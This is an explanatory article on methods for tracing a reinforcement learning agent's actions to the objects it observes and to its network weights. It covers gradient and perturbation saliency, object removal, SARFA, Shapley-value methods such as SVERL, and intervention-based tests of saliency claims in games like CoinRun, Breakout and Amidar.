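# Tracing a reinforcement learning agent's decisions to the objects it observes and to its network weights

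## What does it mean to trace a decision to an object or to a weight?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and sometimes receives a numerical reward. At every time step it gets an observation, often a small picture of the screen, and returns an action, such as "left" or "jump". Its policy is the function that turns an observation into a probability for each available action. In a modern agent, a neural network computes this function using thousands or millions of weights, which are numbers set by training rather than by a programmer. Tracing a decision means finding which objects in the observation and which weights a particular action depended on.

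Researchers mostly study this in games, where the objects are easy to identify, and five games recur. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) describes three of them, each with levels that a program lays out at random. In CoinRun the player starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right, past saws, pacing enemies and chasms. In Maze a mouse looks for the one piece of cheese. In Heist the player gathers coloured keys from around a maze to open the locks that guard a gem. In the puzzle game Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but cannot pull them, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) presents the largest of the five, a survival game of the same name in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures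 on nine randomly generated floors. The player earns a reward the first time it completes each of 65 achievements.

In the games of Cobbe and colleagues, the agent observes a colour picture of 64 × 64 pixels and chooses from 15 actions, some of which do nothing in a given game. Craftax can give the agent a list of 8,268 numbers instead of a picture. These numbers encode the blocks and creatures in view and the player's inventory, health and hunger.

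The agent learns to maximise the return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Cobbe and colleagues set γ to 0.999, so a coin 100 steps away is worth about 90% of a coin picked up now. Alongside the policy, the network usually computes a value function, which estimates the return from the current observation. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO runs the current policy for a while, then makes several passes over the recorded play. It raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the value function predicted and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any action's probability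 far, typically more than 20%, from its value at the start of the round.

### From pixels to an action

Most networks that process pictures are convolutional. Their basic part is the kernel, a small block of weights. A kernel that covers 3 × 3 pixels of a colour picture has 27 weights, nine each for red, green and blue. The network multiplies each of the 27 pixel values in one patch by its corresponding weight, adds up the products and a constant, and in most designs replaces a negative sum with zero. The result is a single activation. The network repeats this with the same weights, patch by patch, until it has covered the whole picture. The resulting grid of activations is called a channel. A layer has many kernels, each of which produces its own channel.

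A kernel in the next layer takes those channels as input instead of colours, so its activations can depend on arrangements of simpler patterns. After a few layers, activations can depend on something as specific as a coin beside a wall. The network then takes weighted sums of the last activations to get one score per action. It converts the scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, and the agent draws its action from these probabilities. One more weighted sum gives the value estimate.

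A network's weights stay fixed after training, but it computes new activations for every observation. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with 15 convolutional layers and some 3.5 million weights. About halfway through, the network represents a single maze image as 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 in total.

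### The object question and the weight question

A researcher can ask two questions about an action chosen by such a network. The object question is which entities in the observation led to the action, and the weight question is which weights turned those entities into the action. Answering either one requires a comparison with a counterfactual, such as the same frame without the saw or the same network without the weight. An answer to the object question holds for one frame, but the network uses the same weights in every frame, so removing one to explain an action also changes the agent's response to other observations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a whole policy, a stretch of play or a single action. In that scheme, the object question is about single actions, while the weight question is about both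 single actions and the whole policy.

Tracing a decision to an object or a weight is easy to confuse with temporal credit assignment, an older problem in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) reviews this problem, which is to work out how much an action contributed to a later reward. If the agent jumps a saw at step 40 and picks up the coin at step 200, temporal credit assignment measures how much the jump contributed to getting the coin, while the object question is about what in the preceding picture led the agent to jump. The survey leaves out structural credit assignment, which gives credit or blame to individual parameters of a network and is more closely related to the weight question. Training does this repeatedly by computing how a slight change to each weight would alter the error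 and then adjusting the weights, but the weight question is about a network whose weights no longer change.

One can also trace a decision to the training data. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) traced a PPO agent's actions to individual records of its own earlier play, each holding an observation, the action and the reward. It scored each record by how well the resulting weight update lined up with the update that would have made the chosen action more likely. One agent was a simulated car that learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, its most influential records were those in which slowing had turned out well or another action had turned out badly, regardless of what the road looked like. Later, they were mostly scenes of following a car closely.

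This kind of tracing is difficult because every record also changes what the agent does next, and hence what it records next. Hu and colleagues therefore kept to a single round of training. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) follow a record's influence across rounds. In a lunar-landing game, they found records that looked harmful within the round but improved the agent in the long run. Both approaches produce a list of past moments, which may explain how an agent came to jump at saws but does not show whether the saw in the present frame mattered, or through which weights.

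### A worked example

Take an agent so small that the object question and the weight question both have exact answers. It can jump or run on, and its score for jumping is

score = 2 × (saw near) + 0.5 × (coin ahead) − 1

where each bracket is 1 if the thing is there and 0 if it is not. The score for running on is always 0, so the probability of a jump is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). The frame to be explained contains both a saw and a coin.

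| Change | Score for jumping | Probability of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Take away the saw | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Set the saw's weight of 2 to zero | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Take away the coin | 1.0 | 0.73 |

The agent jumped mainly because of the saw, with a small contribution from the coin, and the weight of 2 linked the saw to the jump. Removing the saw and removing its weight give exactly the same numbers because this weight applies only to the saw and the saw affects the score only through this weight, two conditions that may not hold in a deep network.

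### Why the two answers come apart

Suppose that "saw near" is really the activation of a kernel that responds to bright jagged shapes, and that a certain enemy also sets it to 1. Setting the weight to zero then also stops the agent from jumping over that enemy, and a researcher who tried the ablation only on frames with saws would not notice. The network also applies the kernel at every position, so two saws in one frame produce two activations from the same weights. A researcher can remove only the nearer saw from the picture, but disabling the kernel for that saw alone would require rebuilding the network.

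Some weights are not tied to any particular object. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports kernels in a Sokoban network that extend a planned push by one more square in the same direction, for any box anywhere on the board. Such a kernel encodes part of the game's rules, and it would be odd to call it a detector.

The opposite complication arises when an object can affect the action by several routes through the network. If the weight of 2 in the example is split between two detectors that both respond to the saw, each with a weight of 1, removing the saw still lowers the probability of a jump to 0.38, but zeroing one of the weights lowers it only to 0.62. If the network instead multiplies the larger of the two detectors' activations by 2, switching off either detector alone changes nothing. An experimenter who tested the detectors one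 at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though the decision depends on the saw.

Mini and colleagues identified 11 of the 128 channels halfway through a maze-solving network whose activations track the cheese's position. Writing a false cheese position into those channels often drew the agent towards the chosen square, but moving the cheese there worked better. They inferred that the network has other parts that track the cheese, which they had not found.

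A Craftax agent that works from the list of numbers has no shared kernels. Matthews and colleagues tried convolutions for the map but got better results from a fully connected network, in which every input has its own weights. A zombie one square to the left therefore enters through different weights from a zombie one square to the right, so "the weights for zombies" are already scattered in the first layer.

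Observations can be redundant too. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes two hypothetical self-driving cars at a junction where a road sign gives a direction, right, and a distance, 10 miles. The first car uses only the direction and picks a turn at random when it can't read it. The second turns right if it can read either item. Both turn right when the whole sign is visible, so watching them in that situation would not tell them apart. If the direction is hidden, the first car turns right only half the time, while the second still turns right every time. The paper measures each feature's influence with the Shapley value, which is the feature's effect averaged over every order in which the features could be revealed. For the first car, the direction gets 0.5 and the distance gets 0. For the second, each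 gets 0.25.

### An action, a prediction or a result

The examples so far explain the probability of one action. Beechey and colleagues classify this as behaviour. They distinguish it from outcomes, mainly the agent's expected return, and from predictions of those outcomes, such as the agent's own value estimate. An object can affect one of these without affecting another.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, had already described cases where an observed feature affects an agent's action, its value estimate and its results differently. In one, a driver turns left on seeing a certain road sign and right otherwise, and both routes are equally short. The sign determines the turn but doesn't affect the length of the trip. In another, an agent plays noughts and crosses perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so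 the value estimate is 0 on every board and no square contributes to it. But the agent uses the opponent's two marks in a row to decide where to block, and it might well lose if it could not see them.

In their gridworld example, the agent can stand on any of four squares, the best move is always north, and the return is 8 from either square in the lower row and 9 from either square in the upper row. Someone who does not know where the agent stands should predict 8.5. If they learn that it is in the lower row, they should predict 8, so the row gets an attribution of −0.5. The agent itself would go north and collect 8 whether or not it knew its row, so the −0.5 correctly explains the change in the prediction but does not measure any effect on the agent's action or return.

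In agents trained on games like CoinRun, the policy and the value function typically share every layer except the last, but only the policy's scores determine the action during play. Finding that a saw lowers the value estimate is therefore not yet evidence that the saw caused the agent to jump.

Of the three, returns also take the most work to explain. Recomputing a probability or a value estimate takes one pass through the network, but estimating a return takes many whole episodes because the agent draws its actions at random. The explanation must also specify whether the saw is removed for one frame or permanently. Similarly, *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that a question about a training record's influence is incomplete until it specifies what is changed, what happens to the data that come afterwards, and which quantity is measured. If a saw disappears for a single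 frame, the probability of a jump in that frame may fall from 0.82 to 0.38 while the expected return hardly changes, since the agent can still jump in the next frame.

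## How is a decision traced to the objects the agent sees?

In the worked example, tracing the jump to the saw took one subtraction, because "saw near" was a single input that an experimenter could switch off. An agent that plays CoinRun from pictures receives 12,288 numbers per frame (64 × 64 pixels in three colours), and no single number represents a saw. Methods for tracing a decision to objects differ mainly in the changes they make to those numbers and in which change in the output they measure.

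### Scores for pixels

Gradient saliency works with the smallest possible change. For an output f, such as the score for jumping, it gives the input value xᵢ the score

∂f/∂xᵢ

which is the rate at which the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Mathematicians call the full set of these derivatives the Jacobian, so the method also goes by the name of Jacobian saliency. It is cheap. One backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, yields the scores for all pixels at once.

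A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but removing a saw is a large one. In the worked example, the derivative of the jump score with respect to "saw near" is 2 in every frame, including frames that have no saw. The derivative can also be 0 when the agent jumped because of a saw, since making the saw a little fainter changes nothing if the network already has more than enough evidence of it. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the derivative along a path from a blank picture to the real one. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) also objected, in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, that the small change that would raise the output fastest usually leads away from anything that could appear in the game, so a map of such changes is hard to read.

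They blurred one small patch of the frame at a time instead. For a patch centred on a given pixel, the altered frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

where I is the original frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a soft-edged spot that is strongest at the chosen pixel and fades with distance. The saliency of the patch is

S = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

where zₐ is the network's score for action a on the original frame and z′ₐ its score on the altered one, both before conversion to probabilities. Putting the value estimate in place of z gives a separate map for the value function. A grey square would also hide the patch, but it would add a colour and edges of its own, and the network might respond to those. With patches five pixels apart, a frame of 80 × 80 pixels takes 256 extra passes through the network.

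The maps sometimes contradicted what the researchers had concluded from watching the games. One agent beat the built-in opponent at Pong more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. The agent had seemed to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim high. But while the ball approached, nearly all the saliency was on the agent's own paddle and almost none on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that exploits a fully predictable opponent.

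Alternatively, the agent may well have used the ball's position from a moment earlier, because its network has a memory that carries information from frame to frame and the method blurs only the current frame. Such readings of a saliency map are hypotheses. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* tested claims of this kind on Atari games and concluded that saliency maps are better for exploring than for explaining.

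The policy and value maps also differed greatly. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a brick wall, the policy came to depend on the ball and paddle. The value estimate depended more on the corner of the wall where the agent was digging a tunnel. That corner became salient within about 20 frames and remained salient for the next 70.

### From patches to objects

One can turn such a map into a score for each object by outlining the object and combining the pixel scores inside the outline. The result depends on how one combines them. If a saw covers 64 pixels with an average score of 0.02 and a coin covers 16 pixels with an average score of 0.05, the saw has the higher sum (1.28 against 0.80) but the coin has the higher average.

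Scores also spread between nearby objects. In the method of Greydanus and colleagues, the blur still has 61% of its peak strength five pixels from its centre, so an enemy beside a saw gets part of the saw's score. Blurring the inside of a large object of one flat colour changes nothing, so the score there is zero however much the object affects the action.

Adding up the scores in a better way cannot recover all the missing information. If the network can recognise a saw from either half, blurring one half at a time has no effect, so the saw's scores sum to zero even though hiding the whole saw might stop the jump. Squaring the change removes its sign, so an object that made the jump more likely looks the same as one that made it less likely. A high score on a saw also does not show whether its shape, colour or distance from the player mattered.

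### Removing a whole object

Li, Sycara and Iyer (2017), in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided the adding up by removing objects whole. They made small template pictures of the things in a game, such as the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man, and slid each template across the frame to find matches. Then they painted over one matched object at a time in the background colour. Their agents were mostly deep Q-networks, which compute a Q-value for each action, an estimate of the return from taking that action now, and take the action with the highest one. The object's saliency is

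w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a)

where a is the action that the agent chose, s is the original frame and sₒ is the frame without the object. A positive w marks an object that is good for the agent and a negative w a bad one. The cost grows only with the number of objects: one pass for the original frame and one for each object removed.

In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues showed such maps to 40 people. Each person watched a five-second clip of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether three frames of object saliency came from that clip or from another in which Pac-Man was in the same part of the maze but moved differently. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People could therefore read the maps to some extent, but this result doesn't show whether the maps described the agent accurately.

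The formula itself has a gap. It tracks the value of the chosen action and ignores the alternatives, yet the agent's choice depends on how the actions compare. Gupta, Puri and colleagues (2020), in *Explain Your Move*, designed a score called SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) to close it. They convert the Q-values to probabilities in the way that a policy network converts its scores, and compute

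S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp), with K = 1 / (1 + D)

Δp is the fall in the chosen action's probability when the object or patch changes. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities of the other actions have shifted relative to one another. S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so it is high only if the chosen action's probability falls and the relative probabilities of the other actions stay much the same.

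The three scores can differ completely. In a hypothetical example, an agent jumps with probability 0.60, runs on with probability 0.30 and waits with probability 0.10, and its Q-values are the scores z in the blurring formula.

| Object removed | Effect on the Q-values | New probability of a jump | Squared change, ½Σ(z − z′)² | Object saliency | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end of the level | All three fall by 1 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 1.0 | 0 |
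| Gem on a ledge above | Jumping falls by 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.13 | 1.5 | 0.52 |
| Saw on the ground ahead | Running on rises by 1.6 | 0.27 | 1.28 | 0 | 0.48 |

The distant coin makes every action more valuable and doesn't affect the choice, but it gets the highest squared change and a sizeable object saliency. The saw more than halves the chance of running on, but object saliency misses it altogether because a jump is worth the same with or without the saw. SARFA ranks all three objects sensibly. Its factor K slightly lowers the saw's score because removing the saw also shifts the balance between running and waiting. This reduction is debatable, since a hazard that rules out running on is a good reason to jump.

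Gupta and colleagues tried SARFA on chess, Go and three Atari games. Chess suits it well because the pieces are already separate objects. The score also depends on the move, so they could draw a different map for each of the top three moves in a single position.

### When two objects act together

Suppose an agent jumps whenever a saw or an enemy is near, and both are near in the same frame. Removing either object alone doesn't prevent the jump, because the other still triggers it, so both get a score of 0. If another agent jumps only when both are near, removing either one prevents the jump, so each gets a score of 1 and the scores for a single jump add up to 2.

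The solution is to test every combination of objects. Let v(C) be the probability that the agent jumps when the frame contains only the objects in the set C.

| Objects in the frame | Jumps for saw OR enemy | Jumps for saw AND enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Saw only | 1 | 0 |
| Enemy only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort, turns these probabilities into one share per object. For object i out of n, averaging over every order gives

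φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C of the other objects and |C| is the number of objects in C. With two objects, both weights are ½. For the OR agent, the saw's share is

½ × [v(saw) − v(neither)] + ½ × [v(both) − v(enemy)] = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½

and for the AND agent it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. The enemy gets the same by symmetry, so in both cases the shares add up to the one jump there is to explain.

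Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole effect. Objects that make the same difference in every combination get equal shares. An object that never makes a difference gets nothing. If two games are combined in a weighted average, their shares are averaged with the same weights. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament of 100 in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. No party can pass a law alone, but any two can, so each gets a third of the credit, even the one with 2 seats.

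In the original worked example, where the saw adds 2 to the jump score and the coin adds 0.5, the Shapley values are 0.45 for the saw and 0.10 for the coin. They sum to the full rise in jump probability, from 0.27 with neither object present to 0.82 with both. Removing one object at a time gave nearly the same values, 0.44 and 0.09, because the two objects hardly interact.

Shapley values do lose something. Half a jump each is the answer for the OR agent and for the AND agent, although the two would behave quite differently in a frame with only a saw. The difference shows up in the interaction between the objects,

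v(both) − v(saw) − v(enemy) + v(neither)

which is −1 for OR and +1 for AND. Anyone who wants to know what the agent would do without the saw needs this number as well as the shares.

### Absent or unknown

So far v(C) has described a frame from which some objects are absent. In SVERL (Shapley values for explaining reinforcement learning), Beechey and colleagues instead treat the features outside C as unknown. A frame without a saw is good news for a player, but a frame that may contain one is not.

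SVERL needs to assign an action to an agent that lacks part of its observation, and a trained policy is undefined for such input. One could train new agents on partial observations, but they would be different agents. One could put a special "unknown" marker in the input, but the network never learned what the marker means. SVERL takes an average over the agent's own experience:

v(C) = E[ π(a | S) | S_C = s_C ]

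This is the average probability of action a over the states the agent visits in which the known features have their present values, weighted by how often it visits each one. In the worked example, suppose half the frames with a coin also have a saw. If the saw is unknown, the probability of a jump is halfway between 0.82 and 0.38, or 0.60. Hiding the saw therefore lowers the probability of a jump by 0.22, while removing it lowers the probability by 0.44.

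The formula above is the conditional version, which accounts for which features occur together. The marginal version fills in the unknown features with values from random moments of play, regardless of the known features. Consider a policy that jumps exactly when a saw is near, in a game where saws appear half the time and a warning light always appears with them. In a frame with both, the conditional version gives the saw and the light 0.25 each, since either is enough to predict a jump. The marginal version gives the saw 0.5 and the light 0, but it has to run the policy on frames with a saw and no light, which never occur in the game.

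Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version. They argue that a network's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret, and that neural networks use nearly every input a little anyway, so giving unused features exactly zero matters less than it seems. But the conditional version has a serious drawback for tracing decisions to objects. It cannot distinguish their two self-driving cars, one of which uses only the direction on a road sign while the other can also use the distance. When SVERL fills in the unknowns from the states the cars actually visit, direction and distance get 0.25 each for both cars, because both cars make the same turns at every sign they meet.

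The same would happen in CoinRun, where the coin comes into view together with the right-hand end of the level. Even if the policy responded only to the end of the level, the conditional version would give the coin an equal share of the credit. The marginal version could separate the two, and so could moving the coin, but both would need frames unlike those in training.

### Separate shares for actions, returns and predictions

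SVERL runs the Shapley calculation three times, each with a different definition of v. For behaviour, v is the average action probability just given. For predictions, v is the same average with the value estimate in place of the action probability.

For outcomes, v is the return the agent would get if it had to act on the partial information whenever it reached the state in question and followed its normal policy everywhere else. At the second junction on the car's route, each move gives a reward of −1, arriving adds 10, and a wrong turn ends the trip. With the sign in view, the return is 9. Without it, the car has to guess and gets 9 or −1 with equal chance, which averages 4. The sign therefore adds 5 to the average return at this junction, with 2.5 credited to direction and 2.5 to distance.

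A game of Mastermind shows why one set of shares is not enough. The code has two letters, each A or B, and the agent loses a point for each wrong guess. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. It then guesses BA. The clue gets a large positive share for behaviour, because it led to this guess, and for outcome, because it narrowed down the possible codes. Its share for the prediction is negative, because a clue of 1 leaves two possible codes while a clue of 0 would have left one, so the clue lowers the expected score.

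### The cost, and two ways to reduce it

A frame with n features has 2ⁿ combinations of known and unknown features, and the conditional version requires an average over states for each combination. Beechey and colleagues describe a 4 × 4 Minesweeper board, with 16 features, 65,536 combinations and about 175,000 states, as the practical limit for exact calculation. A Craftax observation has 8,268 numbers, so exact calculation is infeasible if each number is a feature. Treating whole objects as the features greatly reduces the computation. Eight objects have only 256 combinations, and if "unknown" means painted over, each combination takes one pass through the network.

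FastSVERL, the method in Beechey and Şimşek's *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), replaces the exact calculation with two further networks. The first receives a state with some features blanked out and is trained to predict the policy's action probabilities on the full state. Many full states look the same once those features are missing, so the network can't predict the probabilities exactly. Its error is lowest when it predicts their average over those states, which is v(C).

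The other network takes a full state and outputs one share per feature. Training adjusts the shares so that, for randomly drawn sets C, the shares of the features in C add up as nearly as possible to v(C) − v(none). A final correction spreads any surplus or shortfall in the total equally over all the features. The OR agent jumps with the saw alone or the enemy alone, so the best-fitting share for each is 1. These add up to 2, which is 1 too many, so the correction subtracts ½ from each and leaves the correct shares of ½ and ½. With more features, the method draws some set sizes more often than others so that the corrected fit still gives the Shapley values.

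On a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where exact values are available, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. This means a typical error of less than 0.1, which is small enough to find the main features but too large to rank features with similar values. Errors in the averages also caused errors in the shares. In versions with 24, 30 and 36 features, the largest of which has at least 280 billion states, training took about 1.1 to 1.3 million updates for the averages and 0.7 to 0.8 million for the shares, and these numbers did not clearly grow with the size of the game. For the largest game, the exact method would have to evaluate about 69 billion combinations of features for each state.

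Nobody can check the shares in those large games against exact ones. Beechey and Şimşek point out that a low training error means only that the shares fit the learned averages, which may be wrong. They inspected one position in the largest version and found that the agent's recent guesses got most of the credit, while an early guess that had become redundant got almost none, as one would hope.

They also tried training without the network that learns the averages, instead using a single randomly chosen state that matches the known features at each step. This halved the training time, and the shares were as accurate as those based on exact averages. Finding such a state is easy in Mastermind, where many positions share some of their features. It is much harder with pictures, and the researchers name the sparse record of visited states as the main obstacle to using FastSVERL in continuous state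 spaces.

Another way to reduce n is to summarise the image before computing Shapley values. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses a convolutional network to compress four stacked Atari frames into 16 numbers, then computes a Shapley value for each number. It builds on an earlier method that could handle only two possible actions. ReShap handles 9 in Ms. Pac-Man and 18 in Road Runner, though the agent still chooses one at a time. ReShap also trains a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to copy the agent's choices from the 16 numbers.

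In Road Runner, the trees earned 98.9% of the original agent's score when the agent was a deep Q-network and 102.7% when it was a PPO agent. But agreeing with the agent on most states did not guarantee a similar return. In a lunar-landing game, a tree agreed with a deep Q-network on 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of its return, while a logistic regression agreed on 73% and earned almost twice the network's return.

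The summary can't link a decision to objects when the meaning of its features is unknown. One of the Ms. Pac-Man trees first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but nobody knows whether feature 13 has to do with ghosts, pellets or walls. Qian and colleagues list giving the features a meaning as future work. In the lunar-landing game, the inputs are quantities such as speed and angle, so the rules can be read directly.

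### Should an explanation match actions or rewards?

Apart from the outcome version of SVERL, these methods explain what the network computed at one moment. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the wrong thing to explain, because training pushes an agent towards reward and actions are only a means to it. A car that moves left by 0.12 and one that moves left by 0.15 both avoid the oncoming traffic, so explaining the exact figure adds details that do not matter. Conversely, an agent that moves right to catch a ball and one that moves right to dodge another ball take the same action for different reasons.

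Their alternative trains a network to produce a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The agent then acts on the frame multiplied by the mask. The mask scores well if this action earns the same reward as the agent's original action, and a penalty on the mask's total brightness pushes the network to darken pixels the agent doesn't need. Because one can't differentiate through the game, the mask network also learns by reinforcement learning, using PPO.

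In Duckietown, a driving simulator, the agent earns reward for speed and for keeping to the right-hand side of its lane. Masks trained to reproduce the agent's actions highlighted the white lines on both sides and the yellow line in the middle. Masks trained to reproduce its reward mostly highlighted the right white line alone. The researchers then erased lines from the road and measured the agent's return over 100 random seeds. Without the yellow line the agent did about as well as before. Without the left white line it did slightly worse, and without the right one its return fell sharply.

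Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the agent's attention to the yellow line is real, although they call it redundant. The agent's actions on masked frames differed more from its normal actions on roads without the yellow line, and less on roads with extra yellow lines. The researchers take this to mean that the line helps the agent locate the car exactly. If so, the line affects the steering but not the return, like the road sign at a junction where both routes are equally long. They also trained an agent on roads with no yellow line and found that action matching still highlighted one when it appeared. This is weaker evidence than they suggest, because a network can respond to a bright stripe that was absent from its training.

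The disagreement is largely about what to explain. Yang and colleagues grant that action matching helps people predict what the agent will do, and they describe reward matching as a way to find what the agent needs in order to keep performing. The action is the right target for explaining why the agent jumped in this frame.

Reward matching is also less informative when rewards are rare. In Pong, only 1.36% of steps bring a reward or a penalty, so at most steps nearly any action "matches" the original one. The method can compare rewards over several steps instead. When it compared them over ten steps in Duckietown, the highlighted parts of the lines moved further up the road. In a CoinRun level, the only reward is the coin at the end, so the comparison would have to cover most of the level.

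### Effects on a whole task

Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, track the effect of missing information to the end of a task. They study a simulated robot arm whose policy receives pictures from a fixed camera and a wrist camera, the arm's joint and position readings, and an instruction in words. They split one successful run into three to six phases at the points where the arm's movements change. They then assign credit separately to each input in each phase, such as the wrist camera in phase two, which gives 12 to 24 units per task.

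To withhold a unit, the method replaces the input with an average one during that phase, such as the mean camera picture, and lets the robot carry on from wherever it ends up. The value v(C) is the probability that the robot completes the task with only the units in C intact. This accounts for later effects that a one-frame method cannot capture. For example, if the arm reaches slightly to the wrong side in phase one, every later camera picture changes too, and the robot may or may not recover.

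Because each measurement takes a full run, Kim and Park sample 128 random orders in which to add the units. For a task with 20 units, this takes 2,688 runs, whereas computing the exact values would require measuring more than a million combinations. In small artificial games with known answers, the sampled values were off by less than 0.03 on average.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between neighbouring phases. Each ranking method was scored by withholding the one to five units it ranked highest and measuring how much success the robot lost. A higher score means that the method found more important units. The Shapley ranking scored 0.81. Ranking units by withholding them one at a time scored 0.78, which is not clearly worse than the Shapley ranking. Ranking units by how much they changed the immediate action scored 0.67, and random ranking scored 0.28.

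The difference appeared when they did the reverse and gave the robot only the top-ranked units. The Shapley ranking then scored 0.10 and the one-at-a-time ranking 0.02. Both scores are low because the robot rarely succeeds with so little information. The gap would be expected if some units can substitute for others, since removing units one at a time misses those that have a substitute.

They also measured the interaction between pairs of units from different phases, using the same four-term difference that separates OR from AND. About 31% of the pairs had a negative value, which indicates OR. Among those pairs, the later unit added 0.025 to the probability of success when the earlier unit was intact and 0.082 when it was missing. The later information therefore mattered about three times as much when the robot lacked the earlier information.

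None of these units is an object, so a large share for the wrist camera in phase two does not show whether the robot needed to see the bowl, the plate or its own gripper. Painting objects out of the camera pictures would allow the same calculation to treat them as units. With ten objects in place of the two cameras, a five-phase task would have 60 units, and the calculation would take 7,808 runs.

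## How can such an explanation be tested?

An attribution is a claim about an agent that an experiment can show to be wrong, but for years hardly anyone ran such experiments. Atrey, Clary and Jensen's *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020) reviewed 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map. In 11 of them it found 46 claims about agents for which such a map was used as evidence. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three were supported by further experiments. In one of those cases, researchers who suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route put an extra pellet beside the path. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated the moves it had made in training.

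Some of the other claims could not be tested. One was that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of a result that would count against this. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating claims in a fixed form that names the salient concept, the representation the agent has therefore learned, and the behaviour this leads to. For example, a claim about Breakout might be that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to recognise a half-finished tunnel, which leads it to steer the ball there. Stated this way, the claim predicts what should happen if the tunnel moves.

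### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey and colleagues describe the agent and the game as a chain of causes. A rendering program turns the game's state, such as the positions of the ball, paddle and bricks, into pixels. The network turns the pixels into scores for the actions, and the chosen action changes the state. Blurring a patch or painting over an object changes the pixels after rendering, so it may produce a picture that no state of the game could, and that the network wasn't trained to respond to. If the experimenter changes the state instead, the rendering program draws the new picture, including any shadows and overlaps.

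They distinguish three kinds of intervention by what changes.

| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Same | Mirroring the Breakout wall, tunnel included |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes too | Teleporting the player to a new position |

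In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that changes more than the one thing it is meant to change. Whether an intervention is fat-handed depends on the hypothesis being tested. For example, moving a saw three squares to the right doesn't change whether there is a saw, but it may change whether there is a saw within jumping distance. Most saliency methods distort the agent's input. A semantics-preserving change gives a sharper test, because an agent that has really learned a concept should respond to that concept in much the same way wherever it appears.

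### Three claims about two games

Atrey and colleagues made such changes with ToyBox, a rewritten set of Atari games in which an experimenter can set every part of the state. They trained agents on two of the games with A2C, a method related to PPO, and computed Jacobian, blurred-patch and object saliency for each altered state.

The first claim was that a Breakout agent aims at tunnels. Sliding the whole wall sideways keeps the tunnel intact, so the saliency should have moved with the tunnel. Instead, the saliency on the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not reappear. Mirroring the entire scene did not preserve the pattern either. The saliency on the tunnel therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's position, which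 should not affect an agent with a general notion of a tunnel.

The second claim concerned Amidar, in which the player has to cover every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent might be using the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to 0 every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, and making it count down from 3,000. Each intervention changed the reward the agent collected over 1,000 steps, usually because the agent died early, but the score's saliency followed almost the same course as in unaltered games. Across the four interventions, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in object saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274.

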